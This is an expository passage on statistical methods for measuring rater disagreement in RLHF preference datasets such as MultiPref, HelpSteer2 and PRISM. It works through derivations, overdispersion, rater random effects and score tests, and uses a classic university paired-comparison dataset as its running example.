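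Even a correctly identified cause of disagreement can be compatible with a single type of rater. People may want a short answer when they are tired and a long one when they are curious. Underspecified tasks are an even clearer case. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt. A rater could favour either reading and switch a week later. To establish a type, an analyst would need to show that the same people keep preferring the short or the literal response.

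### Reward models on diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They recorded the probability that each Bradley–Terry model assigned to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5. For MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, this probability averaged 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on all individual labels. They report similar predictions for diverging pairs and pairs with high agreement. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the responses when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points when raters had significant preferences in opposite directions.

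The models' confidence on diverging pairs may be justified. A pair that splits three to one counts as diverging, but the correct pooled prediction for it is 0.75. However, the models fail to distinguish such pairs from those on which raters agree.

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained models that output a distribution of scores, as distributional preference learning (DPL) does. Their mean-and-variance version is trained on the full spread of votes, including ties and the strength of each preference. It also allows the two responses' scores to be correlated during training, whereas DPL treats them as independent. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each model identified diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair (0.5 for random guessing).

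The reported gain in AUROC over standard reward models is 0.16. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels to 0.615 for the mean-and-variance model. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.488 for the regression model to 0.648 for a model that predicts the distribution of the 1-to-5 scores. Models trained with the original DPL loss reached 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2.

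Both baselines were worse than guessing, and the new models beat chance by only 0.115 and 0.148. The baselines also assumed that a small difference in reward indicates a divisive pair, and on MultiPref this seems to be backwards. Nemotron, a much larger reward model from NVIDIA, had an AUROC of 0.400 there. Treating its *large* differences as the sign of a divisive pair raises the AUROC to 1 − 0.400 = 0.600, almost as good as the distributional model. Picking the direction after seeing the result somewhat favors Nemotron, but the reversed score suggests that an ordinary reward model already contained much of the information.

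Even a high AUROC would not establish that there are different types of rater. The label "diverging" comes from a single round of votes, so a model that only detected confusing prompts would also score well.

### What the answer form determines

In addition to +1 for A and −1 for B, Saravanan and colleagues code "no preference" as 0, and they describe disagreement on a pair with three quantities. Let m_i be the average answer that rater i would give if asked many times. Then

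- μ, the average preference, is the mean of m_i across raters;
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m_i across raters;
- α is the share of answers that express no preference.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. If people without a preference pick at random, the other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, if 70 percent of raters choose A, μ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Persistent disagreement could then be anything from 0, if every rater has the same 70 percent chance of choosing A, to 0.84, if 70 percent of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The share without a preference could be as high as 0.6, if 40 percent of answers are genuine votes for A and the other 60 percent are random clicks.

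A study can recover all three quantities only if it has both repeat labels, which determine τ, and an option to abstain, which determines α.

MultiPref lets raters declare a tie, and HelpSteer2 lets them give both responses the same score. Both datasets therefore provide information about α, although a tie may mean "equally good" or "impossible to compare". They provide no information about τ, because every label on a pair comes from a different person.

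### Deriving persistent disagreement from two rates

The link between τ and the two disagreement rates follows from a short calculation. Consider a form that forces a choice, so every answer is +1 or −1. The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and therefore

P(disagree) = (1 − average product) / 2

Two different raters answer independently, so their average product is μ · μ = μ². One rater's two answers are also independent if each is a fresh judgement, but both have the same mean m_i. The average product across raters is then the average of m_i², which equals μ² + τ because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This gives

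D_between = (1 − μ²) / 2

D_within = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

D_between − D_within = τ / 2

Suppose two raters disagree 40 percent of the time, and one rater contradicts their own earlier answer 25 percent of the time. Then τ = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. The variance of a single label is 1 − μ² = 2 × D_between = 0.80. Persistent disagreement accounts for 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5 percent of this variance, and variation within raters accounts for the remaining 62.5 percent.

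The identity holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages over many pairs if both rates come from the same pairs. Taking the within-rater rate from easy comparisons and the between-rater rate from hard ones would create a gap even without persistent disagreement. If ties are allowed, the analyst can replace the disagreement rates with average squared differences between answers. The between-rater average minus the within-rater average is then 2τ.

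Raters can disagree persistently without forming opposing camps. With the rates above, half the raters might choose A almost every time while the other half choose it 45 percent of the time. Alternatively, three quarters might choose A 88 percent of the time and the last quarter only 25 percent of the time. In both populations, two different raters disagree 40 percent of the time and a rater who answers twice gives different answers 25 percent of the time, but only the second population contains a group that clearly prefers B. Two answers per rater are enough to estimate the variance of m_i, but finding the shape of its distribution takes more.

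### Memory and changing conditions

Memory alone could produce the same estimate. Suppose raters have no persistent disagreement, so both rates are really 40 percent. If raters copy their earlier answer in three eighths of the repeats, D_within falls to 25 percent, and the analyst again estimates τ as 0.30.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people often remember their choices poorly. In its experiment, fifty participants compared AI responses and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected, and participants failed to notice 91 percent of the time. But raters in repeat-label studies could still copy their earlier choices, because they see both responses again and may recognise the one they liked. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons that matched their original choice even though they had not reported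 the swap.

A longer delay reduces copying, but it also gives the rater more time to change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that prolonged stress at work may shift what raters reward, but has no data for this yet. If such shifts occur, two answers from the same stressful afternoon would agree and seem to reflect a lasting taste, while answers from different months might not agree. So whether a preference looks persistent depends on the interval between answers. If stress shifted all raters in the same direction, the shift would not show up in either disagreement rate.

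### From one pair to a rater type

Raters may answer one comparison consistently without belonging to a type that is useful for other comparisons. One person might always prefer the short answer about necklaces, because jewellery doesn't interest her, and the long answer about Schrödinger's cat, because she studies physics. Another might prefer the reverse. Repeat labels would show persistent disagreement on both pairs, but "likes short answers" would describe neither person. Training a separate model for people who chose the short necklace answer would gain a developer nothing on physics questions.

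An analyst can look for a type that carries over by testing whether a rater's answers to some pairs predict their answers to others. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a test in which a language model predicts a person's labels from examples of that person's other judgements. With eight examples from the same person, its accuracy was 50.1 percent for harmlessness and 52.5 percent for helpfulness, compared with 46.0 and 48.3 percent with eight examples from other people. Something about the individual carries over, but it improves accuracy by only about four percentage points.

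The pattern that carries over from pair to pair may be a labeling habit, such as choosing "tie" whenever in doubt, rather than a taste. On the pairs with a majority label, guessing each rater's most frequent harmlessness label was right 50.2 percent of the time, against 49.0 percent for the language model. For helpfulness, the language model did better, with 52.7 percent against 46.4 percent.

MultiPref has the rater identities that such a test requires. Each rater judged roughly 200 pairs, though sources disagree on whether there were 189 or 227 raters. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters are anonymous in the public data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats each label's position in the list as a rater's identity and finds that some positions have higher average scores or larger differences between responses. But the same position doesn't identify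 the same person across pairs. Later positions also exist only for pairs with more raters, so the pattern may reflect which pairs received extra labels.

MultiPref also records which raters are experts and which are crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two groups on the same pairs and found substantial disagreement, although both groups produced the same ranking of six language models. The comparison covers only pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. This restriction doesn't rule out chance as the cause of the disagreement, because if all four raters tossed coins, the two groups would still contradict each other on half of such pairs.

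A sharper check uses the pairs that split two to two. There are six ways to choose which two raters favour A, and two of these put the experts on one side and the crowdworkers on the other. If expertise made no difference, about a third of the even splits would separate the groups this way. A clearly higher share would be evidence that the two groups have different standards. Expertise would then be hidden context for a pooled model that ignores it, but not unobserved heterogeneity, since the dataset records it.

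### How consistent raters are with themselves

People are rarely asked to judge the same pair of chatbot responses twice. The most direct recent evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that use personal information from their earlier chats. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

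They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent where they had originally found one response much better, and 59 percent where they had found it slightly better. The other 32 percent includes any switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would run from about 57 to 78 percent, but the actual uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people.

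The study has no between-rater rate, since all participants judged responses to their own queries, but the identity still gives an upper limit on τ. Two raters with forced choices disagree on at most half of the occasions, so if D_within were 32 percent, τ could be no more than 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36. Given the margin of error, this limit could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.56. If MultiPref's raters are equally inconsistent, which is unknown, a large part of their disagreement isn't persistent.

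Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more broadly that many labels don't express a preference at all. Their evidence is ratings from 0 to 100, not choices between two responses. They searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and counted a case as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 cases (20 percent) were inconsistent. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent in 56 percent of their own cases. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent raters contributed far more of the cases.

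Of the 136 inconsistent cases, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and response. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 57 percent of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers with no opinion behind them. This percentage doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the sample included only cases where the ratings differed by 15 points or more.

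They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Across seven pairs of similar prompts, 36 percent of ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful, so consistent raters should have given different scores. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 71 percent of ratings differed by no more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

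Raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The link between inconsistency and lower scores could also arise because the scale ends at 100, so someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

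None of these ratings translates directly into D_within, because a rater who scores every response 20 points higher on a good day would seem inconsistent on the scale but would still choose the same response in every comparison.

Consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Similarity is probably easier to judge than quality, but the design would suit preferences too, since reversing the order also exposes raters who habitually click on one side. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about robot behaviour, had participants repeat 20 of 1,800 scenarios and gave less weight to inconsistent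 participants when combining results.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items needed for such checks, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 lack them too. Having some of the same raters judge these pairs again would cost extra, but it is the only direct way to measure τ on them.

Reading behaviour offers indirect evidence about why raters disagree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs, with the text blurred except where they moved the mouse. Agreement was lower when people read for longer and moved more between the prompt and the responses, which the researchers interpret as a sign of uncertainty. By the reasoning that Echenique and colleagues apply to response times, this fits item ambiguity better than firmly opposed types of rater. MultiPref records how long each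 judgement took, so an analyst could compare diverging pairs with unanimous ones of similar length. Slower judgements on the diverging pairs would suggest that many of their raters were unsure.

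## University comparisons by students: overdispersion and rater effects

Researchers can detect differences between raters even without repeat labels if each person answers several related questions. In one survey, 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics compared six universities where they might spend a semester abroad. The universities were in Barcelona, London, Milan, Paris, St. Gallen and Stockholm. Students compared all 15 pairs and could also answer "no preference". Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser analysed the data in 1998, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses them to show what changes when a model allows one student's answers to be correlated.

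### The pooled scores and the dispersion statistic

Cattelan first fits a pooled Thurstone–Mosteller model, counting each "no preference" as half a vote for either side. London scores 0.98, Paris 0.56, Barcelona 0.33, St. Gallen 0.33 and Milan 0.24, with Stockholm fixed at 0. The model gives London a 66 percent chance of being preferred to Paris, and London won 199 of 303 votes in that comparison.

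The Pearson dispersion statistic measures how well a model fits all the pairs together:

X² = Σ (y − nπ)² / [ nπ(1 − π) ]

dispersion = X² / (number of pairs − number of free scores)

Here y is the number of votes for the first university in a pair, n is the number of voters and π is the fitted probability. Each term compares a squared error with the variance that independent votes would have, so the dispersion should be close to 1 if the model is right. A value clearly above 1 indicates overdispersion.

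The published counts and scores give an X² of about 5.5. The largest term comes from St. Gallen against Stockholm, where the model predicts 190 votes for St. Gallen and the students gave it 180. With 15 pairs and five free scores, there are 10 degrees of freedom, so the dispersion is 5.5 / 10 = 0.55. Half votes vary less than whole ones, which lowers the expected dispersion to about 0.88, and independent votes would produce a result this low roughly one time in five. The pooled model therefore seems to fit well.

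We can learn little from this good fit about whether the students agree. Each student votes once per pair, so differences between students cannot make any single count more variable, and they can even reduce the dispersion. Suppose three universities are equally popular. The pooled model has two free scores for three pairs, so the fit tests only whether votes tend to go in a circle, with London over Paris, Paris over Milan and Milan over London. Score each answer +1 if it follows this circle and −1 if it goes against it. A student who tosses a coin each time has a total of +3 or −3 a quarter of the time and +1 or −1 otherwise, so the variance is 3. A student with a firm ranking can never complete the circle, so the total is always +1 or −1. If every student has a firm ranking and all rankings are equally common, the variance is 1 and the expected dispersion is a third.

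### When the dispersion exceeds 1

Overdispersion can arise when the votes within a count come from the same rater or from a group with similar tastes. If a count contains m votes and any two of them have correlation ρ, its variance is

mπ(1 − π) [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

If an analyst counted votes separately for each class of 30 students, a correlation of 0.05 within classes would raise the dispersion to about 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45.

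The other cause is missing structure across pairs, which makes the fitted probabilities themselves wrong. In an earlier example, half the raters have clear preferences and half choose at random, and no set of pooled scores can reproduce the vote shares of 70, 70 and 74 percent on the three pairs. With 300 votes on each pair, the expected dispersion would be about 9.

The **beta-binomial model** gives each cluster its own probability of choosing the first option, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average probability is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two votes in a cluster is 1 / (a + b + 1). As Cattelan explains, Lancaster and Quade combined this with the Bradley–Terry model in 1983 by requiring the average probabilities to follow that model. Their version allows correlation only between a judge's repeated answers to the same pair and treats answers to different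 pairs as independent. It would therefore add nothing to the Bradley–Terry model for the Vienna students, who saw each pair once.

A **quasi-likelihood correction** keeps the fitted scores and multiplies their variances by the dispersion, so a dispersion of 2.45 would make the standard errors 57 percent larger. The correction works if clustering inflates all the variances by about the same factor, but it would mislead here. A dispersion of 0.55 would shrink the standard errors by a quarter, although correlated answers make the scores less certain. If six universities are equally popular and every ranking of them is equally common, the number of wins a student gives to one university is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. The variance of that number is 2.9, compared with 1.25 for five coin tosses, so the correct standard errors are about 1.5 times the usual ones.

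### Sparse tables

Counting how many students gave each complete pattern of 15 answers could capture how a student's answers are related, but the table would be sparse. Even without ties, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns and only 303 students. Cattelan warns that Pearson's statistic does not follow a chi-squared distribution in such tables.

The chi-squared distribution approximates the distribution of X² well only when expected counts are reasonably large. Suppose each cell has one vote. If the fitted probability is 50 percent, the cell contributes exactly 1 to X² whichever option the rater chooses, so the statistic cannot detect anything. If the fitted probability is 1 percent, the cell contributes 99 when the rater makes the unlikely choice and about 0.01 otherwise, so a few votes determine the result. Chatbot datasets with one label per pair have this problem in every cell.

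One remedy is to simulate many datasets from the fitted model and see how the statistic varies across them. Another is to examine two comparisons at a time. The 15 university comparisons form 105 such pairs, and each pair's table is small enough for 303 students to fill its cells.

### A model with rater effects

A random-effects model gives each student s a personal deviation U from the average score μ of each university:

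log-odds that s prefers i to j = (μᵢ + Uₛᵢ) − (μⱼ + Uₛⱼ)

The deviations have a mean of zero, and the analyst estimates their variances and correlations rather than a separate value for every student. If all the variances are zero, the model reduces to the pooled Bradley–Terry model. A student's general enthusiasm for studying abroad cancels out because it raises both universities' scores equally.

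Cattelan fits a version with normal curves and additional noise for each comparison. The full likelihood would require a five-dimensional integral for each of the 303 students, so she uses a pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of pairs of answers. Her results are on a different scale from the pooled scores, but dividing each score by the standard deviation of the corresponding difference from Stockholm makes them comparable. The rescaled standard errors below are approximate because they treat this divisor as known. Both models in the table treat "no preference" as a separate answer.

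| University | Score (standard error), independent answers | Score (standard error), correlated answers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| London | 1.00 (0.04) | 1.08 (0.07) |
| Paris | 0.57 (0.04) | 0.54 (0.06) |
| Barcelona | 0.33 (0.04) | 0.33 (0.06) |
| St. Gallen | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.29 (0.06) |
| Milan | 0.24 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.06) |
| Stockholm | 0 | 0 |

The ranking stays the same, but the standard errors are about 1.5 times as large, which could change conclusions about close scores. Assuming independence, Cattelan finds that St. Gallen scores significantly higher than Milan, with a test statistic of 1.98 and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. If the standard error of this difference also grew by half, the statistic would fall to about 1.3 and the p-value would rise to about 0.09.

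The estimated correlations suggest that students who like Barcelona also tend to like Milan (0.72), and that those who like Paris tend not to like St. Gallen (−0.50). However, comparisons reveal only differences between universities, so other sets of correlations fit equally well. In one that Cattelan gives, the correlation between Paris and St. Gallen is −0.69, and the small positive correlation between London and Barcelona becomes negative. The data do determine how strongly a student's answers are correlated. In both sets, the tendencies to prefer Barcelona to Stockholm and Milan to Stockholm have a correlation of 0.69, which the pooled model sets to zero.

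Students' recorded characteristics explain some of these differences. Students who know French favour Paris more, and the same is true of Italian for Milan and Spanish for Barcelona. For a management student with good English and French, Cattelan estimates a 46 percent chance of preferring London to Paris and a 41 percent chance of the reverse, compared with pooled estimates of 61 and 28 percent. The correlated model above omits language skills, so its correlations combine recorded and unrecorded differences between students.

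### Testing with products of residuals

Rater effects can be hard to fit with standard software. The R package that includes the student data cannot yet estimate random judge effects, according to its guide, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025). A test that needs only the pooled model is therefore useful.

The residual e of one answer is the actual choice (1 or 0) minus the fitted probability π. If a rater's answers are independent and the model is right, the product of that rater's residuals on two different pairs averages zero. If raters have lasting tastes, the average will be positive for pairs that involve the same taste.

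The test follows from a model with one rater effect. Suppose students differ in how much they like universities in Latin countries (here Spain, Italy and France). Add z·v to the log-odds, where v is the student's personal liking, with mean zero and variance σ². Set z to 1 if only the first university is in a Latin country, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. Averaging a student's likelihood L over the possible values of v gives, for small σ²,

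L(σ²) / L(0) ≈ 1 + (σ²/2) [ (Σ z e)² − Σ z² π(1 − π) ]

The term proportional to v has disappeared because v averages zero. Multiplying out the square gives the squared residuals and twice the products of different residuals. The squared residuals have the same average as the term subtracted at the end, so the evidence about a shared taste lies in the products. Adding these up over all students gives the test statistic:

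T = Σ over students Σ over a < b of zₐ z_b eₐ e_b

This is a score test because it checks, without fitting the larger model, whether the likelihood would rise if σ² were allowed to exceed zero.

In a made-up example, 40 students compare Barcelona with London, Milan with St. Gallen, and Paris with Stockholm, and each pair splits 20–20. Every residual is +0.5 or −0.5. A student who chooses the Latin university all three times, or never, contributes three products of 0.25 to T, or 0.75 in total. Any other student has one positive and two negative products and contributes −0.25. If answers were independent, ten students would be expected to be consistent in this way, and T would average zero. If 18 are consistent, T = 18 × 0.75 − 22 × 0.25 = 8. Under independence, each student's contribution has a variance of 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875, so T has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.1875) = 2.74. T is therefore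 2.9 standard deviations above zero, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.002, even though every pair splits evenly.

The test detects only differences that z captures at least partly. It would have little power if students differed mainly in how much they liked London and Milan, the two universities that specialise in economics. A student who favoured both would turn down the Latin university in the first pair and choose it in the second, which makes the product negative. A significant result could instead reflect differing interest in finance, which would also produce positive products because St. Gallen and Stockholm, the two universities that specialise in it, are both outside the Latin countries. A habit of ticking the first option would have the same effect if the Latin university always came first on the form.

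### A variance cannot be negative

An analyst who can fit the random-effects model may prefer a likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood from adding the rater effect. This statistic usually follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. That distribution is wrong when the extra parameter is a variance, because the null value of zero lies on the boundary of the possible values.

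If raters are identical, chance makes answers from the same rater slightly more alike than expected in about half of large samples, and slightly less alike in the other half. In the first case, the estimated variance between raters is positive. In the second, the likelihood would be highest at a negative variance, which is impossible, so the estimate is zero and adding the variance to the model does not raise the likelihood. The likelihood-ratio statistic therefore follows an equal mixture of a chi-squared distribution with 0 degrees of freedom, which is always zero, and one with 1 degree of freedom.

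Under the mixture, the threshold for a 5 percent test is 2.71 instead of 3.84. A statistic of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.04 under the mixture, but an analyst using the ordinary chi-squared distribution would report 0.08 and miss the heterogeneity. The mixture applies when testing one variance with many raters. Testing several variances together requires a different mixture, and simulation is safer when there are few raters. Cattelan notes that likelihood-ratio statistics based on pairwise likelihood do not follow the usual chi-squared distribution.

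In 1952, Bradley and Terry proposed a test of whether groups of judges agree. The analyst fits separate scores for each group, adds up the log-likelihoods and compares the total with that of the pooled model. With g groups and t items, twice the difference has (g − 1)(t − 1) degrees of freedom, or 5 for two groups of students and six universities. The test has no boundary problem, because one group's scores can be higher or lower than the other's. But the analyst must know the groups in advance, whereas a rater variance can represent differences that nobody recorded.

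### Rater variances in AI evaluations

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) applies a rater-effects model to short stories. Seven readers each compared 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story was by a model trained to reason at length and the other by a model without this training. The readers agreed only slightly more than chance. One preferred the reasoning model's story in 80 percent of pairs and another in 37 percent, while the average was 55 percent. In a Pearson test of whether all seven shared the same preferences, which has six degrees of freedom, these two readers alone contribute about 23 to the statistic. The dispersion is therefore at least 3.9, and the p-value is below 0.001. The dispersion statistic detects differences between raters here because each count contains only one reader's votes.

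The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each combination of three pairings of AI models and six questions about the stories, with random effects for reader and story pair. The reader variance was larger in 12 of the 18 fits, with a median of 0.38 compared with 0.28 for pairs. In six fits the estimated pair variance was exactly zero. A small true variance often produces an estimate of zero when each fit has only 20 pairs and seven readers, so these estimates do not show that all the pairs were alike.

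*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed a much larger set of ratings, later released as the DICES dataset. In it, 252 raters judged whether a chatbot's replies in 1,340 conversations were safe, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports variances for labels on tweets. The table gives the published estimates as shares of the total variance on each model's underlying scale, including the random noise that the model assumes. The first row uses the median variances from the 18 fits.

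| Data | Raters | Items | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story comparisons | 10% | 7% | 83% |
| Chatbot safety ratings | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| Tweet labels | 13% | 79% | 8% |

The researchers who studied stories conclude that the reader matters more than the pair. That fits the first row, but both shares are much smaller than the remainder. The remainder includes momentary noise and tastes specific to one item, such as a reader's dislike of a particular plot, and only repeat labels could separate the two. The shares also depend on which items the researchers chose. Raters account for a similar share in tweets and stories, even though the rater variance is 5.54 for tweets and 0.38 for stories, because the tweets differ so much from each other.

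Rater variances from safety ratings do not apply directly to preference data. A strict rater may call more replies unsafe, but strictness affects both replies in a comparison equally and cancels out, whereas differences in how raters respond to a feature do not. Homan and colleagues also let the effect of a conversation's severity vary between raters. The average effect was about 0.47 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between raters, so a rater two standard deviations below the average would respond about a third as strongly as the average rater. Raters who differ in this way could disagree about which of two replies was better if one was more helpful and the other less harmful.

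Demographics seem to explain little of the difference between the safety raters. The standard deviation of the rater effects was 0.85 without demographic variables and 0.90 or 0.81 with them, depending on the model. But the models may not use the same ratings, since 44 raters did not report their race or ethnicity. Homan and colleagues also report that demographics and the phase of data collection together account for 28 to 30 percent of the variance, which is hard to reconcile with the small change in that standard deviation. Before the analysis, they removed 31 raters as unreliable, partly because they disagreed with others unusually often, which may have reduced the rater variance.

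Other models allow raters to differ in sensitivity instead of taste. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) study language models that judge other models' answers. They multiply the Bradley–Terry score difference by a separate positive number γ for each judge. In simulations that ignored these differences between judges, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score too rarely. More data made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

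On data from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LM Arena, letting judges differ in sensitivity moved GPT-4 from third place to first. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 is better than Claude-v1, because their scores are 0.728 and 0.725 and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Xu and colleagues do not test whether the judges differ, but their model would allow it. A judge's sensitivity, γ, can be above or below 1, so equal sensitivity is not on the boundary of the parameter space. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test would therefore apply, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of judges minus one. Failing to reject equal sensitivity would not show that the judges have the same tastes, because a positive γ cannot represent two judges who prefer opposite answers.

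## Reward models checked rater by rater: calibration and residuals

The Vienna students all compared the same six universities, so an analyst could estimate a score for each university. Chatbot raters mostly judge responses that no other rater has seen. A pooled reward model can still predict their choices, and an analyst can check whether its errors depend on the rater. The check requires rater identities and several answers from each rater.

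### The PRISM conversations

PRISM meets both conditions. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Participants wrote their own opening prompts about any subject, their values or something controversial. They rated responses from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and participants then rated two of its responses at each turn. The models were instructed to stay under 50 words, which limits the influence of length on the ratings.

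Analysts convert these ratings into comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) forms every possible pair within a turn and drops pairs that differ in quality by less than 10 percent. Four ratings give up to six pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because an unusually low rating for one response affects three of them.

Average ratings clearly differ between people, though this need not affect their choices. *PEARL* (2026) reports that the average ratings of 1,395 raters have a standard deviation of 11.5 points. With about 46 ratings per person and a typical error of 25 points per rating, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points.

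The main alternative to PRISM is a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that this dataset has 40 raters with about 3,750 labelled pairs each, far more than any PRISM rater has. PRISM is still the main case here because the published tests on it are better controlled.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for each group

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, raters should choose a response 60 percent of the time across all comparisons where the model gives it a 60 percent chance.

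A reward model can be calibrated across a population of raters but miscalibrated for every one of them. Suppose it predicts a 60 percent chance that a rater will choose the longer of two responses. Half the raters choose the longer one 90 percent of the time, and the other half 30 percent. The average is 60 percent, so the model is calibrated overall, but its prediction is 30 points too low for the first half and 30 points too high for the second.

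A model that knew each rater's group would predict 80 percent of choices correctly (90 percent in the first group and 70 percent in the second), compared with 60 percent for the pooled model. The average log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, would fall from 0.67 to 0.47.

Analysts need to check calibration on comparisons that the model did not see in training. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe, an existing method for fitting personal reward models. LoRe reproduced 61 percent of new choices but 99.5 percent of those in its training data, so the training comparisons would leave almost no errors to analyse.

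### Weighting residuals by a feature

A rater's average residual (actual choice minus fitted probability) for the left-hand response reveals little about taste, because the left-right order is arbitrary. In the table, the rater always chooses the longer response, while the pooled model gives longer responses a 60 percent chance of being chosen.

| Longer response | Predicted chance of left | Choice | Residual for left | Length difference, left minus right | Product |
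|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | 0.6 | Left | +0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| On the right | 0.4 | Right | −0.4 | −1 | +0.4 |

The raw residuals average zero, even though this rater's taste is very strong. Multiplying each residual by the difference in length solves this problem, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of both numbers and leaves their product the same. Some datasets always list the chosen response first, which makes every raw residual positive, but the products are unaffected.

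For rater j, with residuals e, feature differences d and predicted probabilities π, the statistic is

Sⱼ = Σ d e, with variance Vⱼ = Σ d² π(1 − π)

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, summarise a rater's choices with a similar average, multiplying each feature difference by +1 or −1 according to the choice. This average would be positive for every rater in a population that uniformly likes long responses. Subtracting the pooled prediction removes this shared preference and leaves how the rater differs from it.

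To test all J raters together, an analyst can add up their standardised squares:

Q = Σⱼ Sⱼ² / Vⱼ

If the pooled probabilities are right for everyone and answers are independent, Q has an expected value of J and, when each rater has enough comparisons, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J degrees of freedom. Each rater's Sⱼ² − Vⱼ is the same quantity as in the score test for the students, with length replacing location in a Latin country.

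The test can detect fairly small differences between raters. Suppose 1,029 raters each make 15 independent comparisons, and half the raters choose the longer response 65 percent of the time while the other half choose it 55 percent of the time. The expected value of Q is then about 1,179. Under the null it is 1,029, with a standard deviation of about 44, so the excess is about 3.4 standard deviations.

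A large Q can have other causes. If the pooled model underestimates everyone's preference for length, every Sⱼ tends to be positive even if all raters are alike. Pairs formed from the same few ratings have correlated residuals, which Vⱼ does not account for.

### Shuffling rater identities

A permutation test avoids relying on the chi-squared distribution. When several raters have judged the same pair, the analyst randomly reassigns their answers among them, separately for each pair, and recalculates Q. This keeps every pair's vote share but breaks the link between one rater's answers to different pairs. After many shuffles, the p-value is

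(1 + number of shuffles with Q at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Suppose two raters judged the same 40 pairs, differed on 16 of them, and the first rater chose the longer response in 13 of those. If the raters were interchangeable, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2 percent of the time. An error in the model's prediction for a pair can't produce this result, because both raters judged the same pair.

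PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same pair. An analyst would instead have to group comparisons with similar topics, predicted probabilities and length differences, then shuffle within each group whether the rater chose the longer response. Poor matching would make the test less reliable.

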